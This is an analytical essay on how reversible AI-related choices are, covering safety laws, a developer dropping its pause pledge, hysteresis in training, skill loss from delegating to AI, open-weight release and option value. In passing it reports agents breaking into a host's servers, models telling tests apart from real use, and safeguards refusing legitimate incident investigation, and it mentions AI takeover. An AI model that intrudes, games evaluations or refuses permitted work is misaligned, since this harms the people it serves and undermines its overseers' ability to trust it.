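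Statutes carry penalties, but so far they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for a company worth over $1 trillion, so the publicity probably matters more than the fine. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers to publish such frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

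These laws make it hard for a developer to have no framework, or to abandon one secretly. They do much less to prevent changes to what the framework contains. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so it can rewrite its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document the law requires.

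By late 2026, the heads of both companies were asking for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of progress. UA.News reports that he considers voluntary measures insufficient and that, under his proposal, a regulator could block the release of a model it found too dangerous. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan. It has let in outside evaluators, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Unless a law requires these steps, Anthropic can reverse them much as it reversed the pledge.

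### How quickly would a practice disappear?

A simple calculation shows how much the ease of restoring a practice matters. Suppose that every developer follows a practice at the start. Each year a developer that follows it has a chance *a* of dropping it, and a developer that has dropped it has a chance *b* of taking it up again. If *s* is the share of developers that follow the practice this year, next year's share is on average

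*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*.

In the long run the share settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*), whatever it was at the start. The figures below are invented.

| Yearly chance of dropping it | Yearly chance of restoring it | Share following it after 10 years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | 91% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 68% | 67% |

The first row could describe a practice like hiding reasoning from graders, which is easy to drop and hard to restore. Most developers still follow it after five years, but few do in the long run. A law might move the practice to the second row by making developers much less likely to drop it. In the third row, developers drop the practice as often as in the first but find it ten times easier to restore, so the long-run share is the same as in the second. Forethought's advice about preparing for change could help with restoring good practices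 if a developer applied it to those it might lose, for instance by keeping old checkpoints and the staff who know how to use them.

The calculation treats developers as independent, which is too optimistic if they copy each other's retreats. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reports and goals. In that case, *a* would rise each time a developer retreated, and the share would fall faster than the table shows.

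### Does a weak standard lead to a stronger one?

The history of Anthropic's policy is the best argument that a safety pledge can have lasting effects without being permanent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its publication, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since done the same. California, New York and the European Union then drew on these frameworks for their own rules. Legislators find it easier to require something that companies already do, because the companies can hardly claim that it is impossible. For this to happen, the pledge only had to last long enough for others to copy the framework around it.

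Amodei describes a related process that he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safety practice can have increasing returns: each company that adopts it makes job candidates more likely to expect it from the next. (His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and recruits have an obvious reason to praise their new employer's values.)

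The case against is that other companies and legislators copied the easy part, which is publishing a framework. Stopping work when safeguards aren't ready is much harder, and the company that first promised to do so withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. A standard that spreads because it is easy to meet may never become a demanding one, and it can reduce the pressure for anything better by giving the impression that the problem is already solved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) adds that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so encourages others to race too. If he is right that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, leading on safety doesn't justify the added racing.

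A weak standard can also block a stronger one directly. If Congress passed a modest law that overrode state laws, California and New York could no longer set stricter rules, and the companies that had adapted to the federal law would have good reason to defend it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants his five principles to be a minimum and opposes broad preemption of this kind.

So far the weak standards have probably helped. Before 2023, no leading developer published a framework of this sort, and now at least one state's law constrains a company that wants to stop publishing one. But the requirements that became law are the ones that companies were already willing to meet. Neither Anthropic's pledge nor any of these laws has yet been put to the harder test of making a developer hold back a profitable model while its rivals continue.

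## Where do economic hysteresis arguments fail for learned systems?

In Dixit's model, a firm that has paid to adopt something may keep it after the reason for adopting it has gone. This reasoning applies less well to developers and their trained models, because it relies on conditions that factories and workers' skills usually meet but trained models mostly don't. Trained models can also keep traces of their past that the reasoning doesn't account for.

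### Saved weights don't go rusty

Unlike a welder, who has to relearn part of the trade after three years out of work, a model whose weights sit on a disk for that long still gives the same answers with the same probabilities. Storage is also cheap, since a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

A firm in Dixit's model keeps operating at a loss to avoid paying the entry cost again. A developer that stops using a model can reload it later without repeating the training, so it has no such reason to keep the model running. It can also fine-tune a copy for medicine and keep the original, whereas Dixit's firm is either in the market or out of it.

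Saved models do become outdated, because they lack recent information and newer models overtake them. But the same happens to a model in daily use, so this doesn't give the developer a reason to keep using one. (The software that runs the model is different. Somebody has to maintain it, or it may not work on new chips.)

### A short life makes hysteresis brief

A sunk cost can influence a firm only as long as the thing it bought lasts. In the earlier chip example, moving cost $4 million, upkeep was $1 million a year and the discount rate was 10%. If the adapted code lasts forever, as that example assumed, moving pays once the yearly saving exceeds $1.4 million. The threshold rises to $1.47 million if the code lasts 20 years, and to $5.4 million (1 + 4 × 1.1) if it lasts only one, because that year's saving has to cover the entire cost. A developer that has already moved still stays as long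 as the saving is above $1 million.

A short life therefore greatly widens the gap between the thresholds for moving and leaving. But at the end of the year, the developer that moved has no investment left to protect, so it faces the same choice as one that never moved.

Frequent replacement of AI models weakens the effect of past spending on later choices. A factory can last for decades, but OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to outside programmers for less than five months in 2025. A developer can choose its data again whenever it trains a new base model, so the money it spent on the last one shouldn't constrain it for long. The old model may still influence the new one, because developers often train on their earlier models' answers.

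### Gradient descent doesn't weigh costs

A firm inside Dixit's band does nothing because the gain from changing is too small to justify the cost. Plain gradient descent has no such threshold and changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, however small the gradient is.

In a model with a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − *c*)²/2, where *c* is the value that fits the data best, each training step closes a fraction α of the distance between *w* and *c*. If the weight has settled at 1 and the developer switches to data for which the best value is 0, then with α at 0.1 the weight falls to 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.005 after 50. Any change in *c*, however small, would move the weight, so there is no range of values over which it stays where it was.

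Gradient descent also doesn't account for expected changes. A firm may wait for prices to recover, but gradient descent fits the model to the current data even if the developer plans to switch back to the earlier data tomorrow.

Dixit's model can apply to a developer's decision whether to start a training run, because the developer weighs costs, but it doesn't describe how the run changes the weights.

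### Cheaper switching narrows the band

Even where a developer faces a sunk cost, that cost may be falling. In the chip example without uncertainty, the threshold for moving is 1 + 0.1*k*, where *k* is the cost of moving in millions of dollars. Cutting *k* from 4 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 1.4 to 1.05, while the threshold for leaving stays at 1, so the band between them shrinks to an eighth of its former width.

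As before, more of the band remains under uncertainty, but the cut still lowers the threshold for moving. At 10% volatility, the threshold falls from $1.73 million to $1.21 million a year, so a developer that could save $1.3 million a year would now move at once instead of waiting.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. The estimate covers only computing, and it applies to matching an old level of performance, which a developer at the frontier rarely wants to do. The cost of training a frontier model has been rising, so starting again is getting cheaper only for developers that are content to be behind.

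### Porting Bun in eleven days

A large software case from 2026 shows how far the cost of switching can fall. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must write their own instructions for freeing memory. Mistakes in those instructions caused crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. But according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), moving 535,496 lines of code would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they couldn't have improved anything else. He says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time, which is how a firm inside Dixit's band behaves.

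In May 2026, he made the move in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of the model translated each file, and two others checked the result for faults. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The first complete draft didn't run, and sorting out how its parts depended on each other exposed about 16,000 errors. The copies fixed these, then the failing tests, until every test passed on all six types of machine that Bun supports.

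Rewriting Bun in Rust would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and it took 11 days. Doing it by hand would have taken three engineers a year and cost $900,000, assuming $300,000 per engineer. Sumner says that until very recently, choosing a language was "a one-way decision" for a project like his. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who similarly argued that languages used to lock projects in but increasingly don't. If Bun can change language in a week or two, he said, it can drop Rust just as easily.

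Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, but his account has some independent support. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the new version is in real use. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, also concedes that the port worked. But in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that people didn't review most of the million new lines, and that the tests Sumner relied on had let plenty of bugs through in the Zig version. He adds that some of the improvements Sumner reports could have been made in Zig. Kelley isn't neutral either, since he had fallen out with Sumner, but his point about the tests is fair, because they show that the new program matches the old one only in the cases they cover. Sumner reports 19 known faults that the port introduced,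 all since fixed.

The port also shows that old code can still affect its replacement when the economic obstacle to switching has nearly gone. Sumner wanted a close translation that his team would still recognise, so the Rust version kept the Zig version's structure. It also kept at least one old mistake, a counting error that the Zig program had never reached in practice. The port accidentally lowered a limit on the number of filenames, and large projects then ran into the error.

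The case is good evidence about the software around a model, including the training code in the chip example, but weaker evidence about models themselves. Bun's tests contain over a million checks and are written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model should do, so a developer that rebuilds one can't confirm as easily that the new model does everything the old one did.

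### Hysteresis without a sunk cost

So far, the economic argument has predicted too much persistence. It can also predict too little, because a trained system may hold on to its history when there is no sunk cost at all. Suppose that a model with one weight has the error

*L*(*w*) = (*w*² − 1)²/4 − *hw*,

where *h* is a push that comes from some of the training data. Without the push, the error has two equally deep valleys, at *w* = −1 and *w* = 1, with a ridge between them at 0.

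The weight starts at −1, and the developer slowly increases the push, *h*. The slope of the error is *w*³ − *w* − *h*, so the left valley exists only while *h* is below 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If the developer raises *h* to 0.3 and then removes the push, the weight shifts a little and returns to −1. If the developer raises *h* to 0.4 and keeps it there long enough, the left valley disappears and the weight slides into the right one, where it settles at 1 after the developer removes the push. Returning it to the left valley takes a push of more than 0.385 in the other direction.

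This is hysteresis without any sunk cost or increasing returns. As with Dixit's band, a small, temporary push has no lasting effect. But uncertainty widens Dixit's band, whereas randomness in training can knock the weight over the ridge, which makes the past easier to erase. Large steps can do the same, which may partly explain why Das and colleagues' image networks kept less trace of their starting weights when the learning rate was higher.

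The remedies differ too. More training of the same kind would leave the weight at 1 indefinitely, however cheap that training was. To move the weight, the developer has to change the data or the training method, or go back to a checkpoint from before the push.

Real models have billions of weights, and training can often get around a ridge in the loss that would stop a single weight. The single-weight example shows only that hysteresis can occur without economic causes. But looking for sunk costs would not have revealed the faint trace of data order that survived in OLMo.

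### Does every loop count as hysteresis?

Two papers from 2026 report that an AI system's history continues to affect it. Neither effect involves a sunk cost, so both might seem to be examples of hysteresis that economists would miss.

Ziegler (2026), in *When Regulation Has Memory*, simulated an agent that tries to keep its internal uncertainty at a target level. A controller adjusts the strength of its corrections, called the gain. Over 30,000 steps, Ziegler raised the target from 0.15 to 0.45 and brought it back down without resetting anything. At the same target, the gain was mostly lower on the way down than on the way up, so the two paths formed a loop. The loop had this direction in eight of the nine combinations of settings.

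A loop alone doesn't establish hysteresis, because anything that responds slowly will produce one. If a thermometer closes a tenth of the gap to the room's temperature each minute, and the room warms by 0.1 degrees a minute, the reading will be about 1 degree too low. When the room cools at the same rate, the reading will be about 1 degree too high. Warming and cooling the room ten times more slowly cuts the lag to a tenth, and once the room's temperature stops changing, the thermometer catches up.

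Ziegler's controller is slow by design. At each step, it adds to the gain

α × (rate of change of uncertainty) + β × (uncertainty − target),

where β is 0.0002. The second term adds up past errors. If uncertainty were on average just 0.01 away from the target during one half of the run, that term alone would change the gain by 0.0002 × 0.01 × 15,000 = 0.03, when the gain started at 0.08. Ziegler used only one speed and ended each run as soon as the target returned to 0.15. Holding the target there would show whether the gain drifts back to its old value, and a slower run would show whether the loop shrinks. Until somebody tries this, the loop shows that the gain depends on recent history, which is path dependence on the loose reading, but it may be no more than lag. The agent also follows rules that Ziegler wrote rather than learned ones, so the experiment reveals little about trained models.

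The other paper, *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), does study trained models. It tests whether a language model that does something once in a conversation is more likely to do it again. The behaviours it covers are refusing a request, giving a false answer, and sycophancy (here, going along with the user's view of their own answer). For each one, it treats the conversation as a Markov chain with two states, present and absent, and adds the probabilities of staying in each. This sum, called the trace, is 1 if there is no carryover. It averaged 1.31 across three open models and six sets of questions.

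Refusals carried over most. On one set of risky requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, a gap of 57 percentage points. In a two-state Markov chain, each further request multiplies the gap by the same 0.57, so it would fall to about 32 points at the second request after the original refusal or answer, 19 at the third and 6 at the fifth. Under this model, the refusal rate would eventually settle at about 77%, however the conversation started.

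The chains that Simhi and colleagues measured are ergodic, and the starting state has little effect after a few exchanges. They describe the models as trapped, partly because carryover was stronger when a model's internal activity differed more between the two states. But an absorbing state would need a staying probability of 1, and two such states would give the transition matrix a trace of 2. Past behaviour affects real conversations slightly more than the chains predict, since behaviour two or three turns back still had a small effect.

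Some of the measured carryover may not come from history. The questions in each conversation were on similar subjects, and a model may refuse two similar requests because both are dangerous. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the subjects, the average trace fell to 1.06. For one model, they also compared answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. Adding up the probabilities they report gives an average trace of about 1.10. That is a small effect of history, though the comparison used a selected set of questions.

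Carryover in conversations also fits the definition of hysteresis poorly. An earlier refusal influences the next answer because it is still in the text the model processes, so the cause is still present. Starting a new conversation removes the influence, because the weights haven't changed. If a developer trains on the conversation, however, the refusal could leave a trace in the weights.

### People still lose their skills

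The economic conditions for hysteresis fit the people around a model much better than the model itself. If a developer's staff stop checking training data by hand and lose the skill, the developer can't reload it from a disk as it could a saved model. It has to train people again or hire new ones. Blanchard and Summers's explanation of lasting unemployment through lost skills can apply here.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how a person could lose a skill by handing work to AI. Let θ be the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the share of tasks they delegate. The AI's skill is *a*. The model's two equations give the rates at which skill and delegation change:

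θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

*p*′ = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, the tasks the person does alone raise their skill, and the tasks they delegate lower it at a rate set by Δ. In the second, (1 − θ)² and (1 − *a*)² are the expected losses from the person's work and the AI's. The person shifts tasks toward whichever has the lower expected loss, at a speed set by κ. The factors θ(1 − θ) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep θ and *p* between 0 and 1.

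If a person always delegates the same share *p* of their work, their skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*) wherever it began, so history doesn't matter in the long run. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates 30% of their work ends up with a skill of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54.

The result changes when delegation responds to performance. Delegating lowers the person's skill, so the AI looks better by comparison and the person delegates more. The system then has two stable outcomes, one where the person has full skill and delegates nothing, and one where they delegate everything and have no skill left. There is a balance point between the two where the person is exactly as good as the AI and delegates a share of (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + Δ*a*).

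With the AI's skill at 0.5 and Δ at 2, the balance point is at one third. Suppose two people both have a skill of 0.5, but one delegates 30% of their work and the other delegates 40%. The first practises enough to improve, overtakes the AI and gradually stops using it. The second gets worse and delegates more until the skill is gone. A busy month that pushed the first person from 30% to 40% could put them on the second path, and they would stay on it after the month was over, which is hysteresis in the full sense.

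A better AI makes people more likely to end up with low skill. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the balance point moves to a person with a skill of 0.8 who delegates only 11%. The person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% now loses the skill too. As the AI approaches perfection, nearly everybody loses it, whatever their starting point, so there would be little path dependence left.

The person may not notice the problem for some time. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who delegates to an AI with a skill of 0.5 does better at first, but falls behind a similar person without AI no later than when that person's skill reaches 0.5. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the equations give a maximum period about seven times as long. The apparent benefit can therefore last longest when the risk of losing the skill is greatest.

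Taking the AI away restores the skill in this model, but slowly if little is left. Without delegation, the first equation becomes θ′ = θ(1 − θ)². Skill takes between seven and eight times as long to reach 0.5 from 0.01 as from 0.4. An organisation that notices the loss late has to wait much longer for its staff to recover.

It could act earlier by making delegation less attractive, for example by requiring people to explain any AI work they submit. Huang and Vishnoi represent this as a penalty λ added to the AI's expected loss. With *a* at 0.8 and λ at 0.21, the total is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as for an AI with a skill of 0.5. The person who delegates 30% would then keep their skill, even though the AI is as good as before.

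Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as stylised and haven't fitted it to data on real people. Some of its extremes come from simplifying assumptions. Skill falls to zero because people in the model learn nothing from the AI's work. When Huang and Vishnoi relax this assumption, the low-skill outcome remains, but at a higher level of skill. Highly skilled people give up AI entirely because the model has no tasks that a person and an AI do better together. The exact thresholds therefore mean little. The finding that two stable outcomes appear only when people adjust how much they delegate is more useful, and researchers could test it by following the same workers over time.

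### What a reset depends on

Saved weights don't decay, but an economist could still object that reloading them is only a small part of undoing a choice. The developer also needs a checkpoint from before the mistake, data without the fault, people who know how to use both, and enough time to repeat the training. If each of these has an independent 80% chance of being available, the chance of having all four is about 41%.

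The Bun port similarly depended on the team's existing tests, which would work in any language, and on Sumner's expertise. He knew the program well enough to recognise bad translations and had moved similar code between languages by hand five years earlier. If the team had delegated everything to AI for years, as people do in Huang and Vishnoi's low-skill ending, the same model might have produced a much worse port. The team also needed access to that model. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

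Developers have promised to keep some of what they would need to reverse past choices. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights helps if somebody wants an old model back, but undoing a mistake made halfway through pretraining requires an intermediate checkpoint and the original data.

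Time may be the scarcest resource for a developer that wants to reverse a past choice. Suppose returning to an earlier checkpoint costs $20 million in computing and delays the developer by two months, and each month behind its rivals costs $100 million in lost sales. The total is $220 million, and making computing ten times cheaper would lower it only to $202 million. Having every rival wait too would help far more, as it would with costly safeguards.

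This objection is largely right about developers at the frontier, and it means that falling computing costs alone won't make their choices easy to reverse. But it also implies that competition and anything the developer failed to keep are what constrain it, rather than the money it spent on the old model. It would face the same delay if the old model had cost nothing. If it deleted the checkpoint it needs, it can still train a new model from scratch, but Dixit's calculation must then include the full cost of training again.

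## Which AI choices cannot be taken back, and what is waiting worth?

A developer that has published a model's weights can't get them back, no matter how much it spends. How hard a choice is to undo depends partly on cost, but more on how many other people have to cooperate.

| Choice to undo | Who has to cooperate | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt | One employee with access | Conversations that have already happened |
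| A training choice | The developer's own staff | Traces in text the old model wrote |
| A product launch | Customers, unless the developer is willing to lose them | Habits, and software that relies on the product |
| A law | A legislature | Whatever companies built to comply |
| Published weights | Everyone who has a copy | Any copy that somebody kept |
| A published method | Everyone who has learned it | Anything people remember or can work out again |

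Ranking these choices by cost alone would give a different order. Switching off a product is quick, whereas retraining a frontier model from scratch can take months and hundreds of millions of dollars. But within three days customers got OpenAI to promise to bring back GPT-4o, and they have no such power over a training run. Retraining also doesn't always mean starting from scratch. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai built it on the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. Z.ai could therefore reverse any of those improvements without repeating pretraining.

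Repealing a law is slower, but one vote can end it for everybody.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Imagine that 1,000 people have copies of a model, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each has a 99% chance of complying. The chance that every copy is deleted is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies survive, and one is enough to replace all those deleted. Real numbers are much larger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

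*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional", because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. Faults are also harder to fix in an open model, because a fix works only where people choose to install it, and anyone who benefits from the fault won't install it. A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every user at once.

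Governments keep some influence after a developer publishes a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, although they don't restore the developer's control.

A published method is even harder to withdraw than model weights. People can take it with them to a new employer, and it may work on models that don't exist yet. Google published the transformer, and its competitors still build on it. Weights go out of date faster. Nobody can recall GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, but few people would now want to. An irreversible choice can therefore stop mattering, though any harm it did in the meantime may last.

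### The case for publishing anyway

The argument over open weights became unusually public in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and many other companies also signed. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

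An incident from the same month supports their point about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards mistook the work for an attack. The staff used open models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

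Permanence can also be an advantage. The security researcher Niels Provos argued in June that no political order can revoke open weights, pointing to users who had lost Claude Fable 5 overnight (Noqta, 2026). A company that has built its software around a model has good reason to want one that nobody can take away.

Amodei replied to the letter in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that these would need China's participation to be effective. Both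 sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on.

They disagree mainly about when to act. The letter calls for protections in response to demonstrated harms, which is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw. Open weights can't be recalled once serious harm has been demonstrated, so the case for testing them before release is stronger.

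The risk of an open release also depends on what people can already download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge with possible weapons uses. But other leading open models did about as well, so the release probably added little risk in that area.

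This test's weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model adds 5% to the existing risk, twenty releases multiply it by about 2.7, even though no single release looks important. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

### What is waiting worth?

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people will know more about its value in a few years, a calculation based only on today's best guess undervalues leaving it alone, because preservation keeps both choices open. Henry (1974) made a similar argument in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

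Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. It applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome. According to the OECD, it arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible and there is an opportunity to learn.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, it brings a further 20 if the model is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, or a loss of 60 if the model is dangerous. These figures are in arbitrary units and count gains and losses to everyone. If the developer waits a year, it gives up the first 10 but learns whether the model is safe.

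| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 | 14 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0.8 × 20 | 16 |
| Release now, with recall possible | 10 + 0.8 × 20 | 26 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 | 4 |

Releasing now does more good than harm on average, with an expected value of 14, but waiting is better, with an expected value of 16. If the developer could recall a dangerous model before the loss occurred, releasing now would be worth 26. Irreversibility therefore lowers the value of releasing now by 12, the expected loss (0.2 × 60) that a recall would prevent.

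Economists use two measures of option value that are easy to confuse (Traeger, 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who is waiting anyway, or 16 − 4 = 12. Dixit and Pindyck's version is the net gain from waiting instead of acting, or 16 − 14 = 2. Only the second counts the benefits lost during the delay, so a large quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting.

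Bernanke (1980) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should commit only when waiting would cost it more than the information it would gain is worth. In the example, the loss from waiting is 10 and the information is worth 12. More generally, if the chance of danger is *p*, the information is worth 60*p*, so waiting is better only if *p* is above one in six. Nobody can estimate the risk of a new model that precisely, so one careful developer could easily put it at 10% and publish now while another puts it at 20% and waits.

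### When waiting doesn't pay

If the developer learns nothing from a year of testing, waiting is worth only 4, and publishing at the start would have been better. Real tests fall between useless and perfect. If they catch a share *t* of dangerous models and never reject a safe one, waiting is worth 4 + 12*t*, which exceeds 14 only if they catch more than five dangerous models in six. This is a demanding standard, particularly since frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Tse and colleagues note.

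Waiting is also worth less if a rival might publish an equally capable model at the end of the year without checking whether it is safe. If the rival does, the later benefits or harms happen whatever the first developer decides. Waiting is then worth 16 − 12*r*, where *r* is the chance that the rival publishes, so a one-in-six chance is enough to cancel its advantage.

A delay that only postpones the danger can still be useful if people prepare for it. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this restricted release led to the discovery of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos was announced, an open model had similar abilities, roughly in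 line with the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured for an earlier one. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, and finding a flaw isn't the same as fixing it, but time to prepare is a real benefit of waiting that the simple example leaves out. If preparation cut the possible loss from 60 to 20, waiting would still be better until the chance of a rival's release reached one half.

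Delay can also have irreversible effects. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. If businesses elsewhere built on another country's models while the rules were in force, lifting the rules might not win them back.

The same reasoning can favour making a rule early. Suppose governments have one chance this decade to agree on safety tests for new models. If they sign, they can still repeal the agreement later, but if they wait for more evidence, they lose the chance. Option value favours the choice that is easier to undo, which in this case is signing.

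When a choice is irreversible and we expect to learn more later, the case for caution holds if the choice is all-or-nothing and its benefits simply add up, as in the example. It can fail for choices about *how much* to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for benefits later.

### Learning without losing control

The example assumes that a developer can learn whether a model is dangerous before publishing it. David Collingridge gave a reason to doubt this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people know what harm the technology does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

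This is the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes it to a technology's effects becoming clear only as people use it widely and build it into their work. If that is true of language models, a developer may learn very little by keeping one in the laboratory for a year. Open weights also worsen the control side of the dilemma, because the developer loses control on the day of release, whereas most technologies become harder to control over years.

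A developer can get some of the benefits of release while it waits by first offering the model through its own service, where it can watch how people use the model and switch it off if necessary. This follows Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. If this brings 6 of the first year's 10 in benefits, does no lasting harm and reveals whether the model is safe, the plan is worth 6 + 16 = 22, compared with 16 for waiting without any release.

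*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. Its model card says that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than the company expected. Z.ai gave the model to vetted security partners and published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen quote a governance researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. (Concordia AI and Z.ai later wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues together, so neither is a neutral judge of the episode.)

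Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model can break into software, but not to fix all the vulnerable software. Even a much longer hosted trial wouldn't test the main danger of publishing a model's weights, because users of a hosted service can't freely alter the weights to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore say that before publishing weights, developers should fine-tune a copy for harmful purposes and measure what it can do.

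## Could choices made now fix the long-run future?

OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2 is irreversible, but it matters less each year. Many people suspect that the effects of nearly all present choices will fade like this over thousands or millions of years, as later events outweigh them. This is the wash-out objection to planning for the distant future. Those who accept it often make an exception for human extinction, because nobody would be left to reverse it. They conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should work on preventing extinction rather than on improving the future if people survive.

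The philosopher William MacAskill argues against this conclusion in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He first questions the exception. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly 50%, the probability that someone would replace us would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it seems, if the replacements were as good as we are.

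Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that must believe human civilisation would be better than its replacements. A similar belief lies behind the fear of an AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. But someone who fully accepts the wash-out objection should think it hopeless to predict which civilisation would be better.

### Which effects would count?

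MacAskill accepts that an effect escapes the objection only if it could easily have been otherwise, lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's life, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be.

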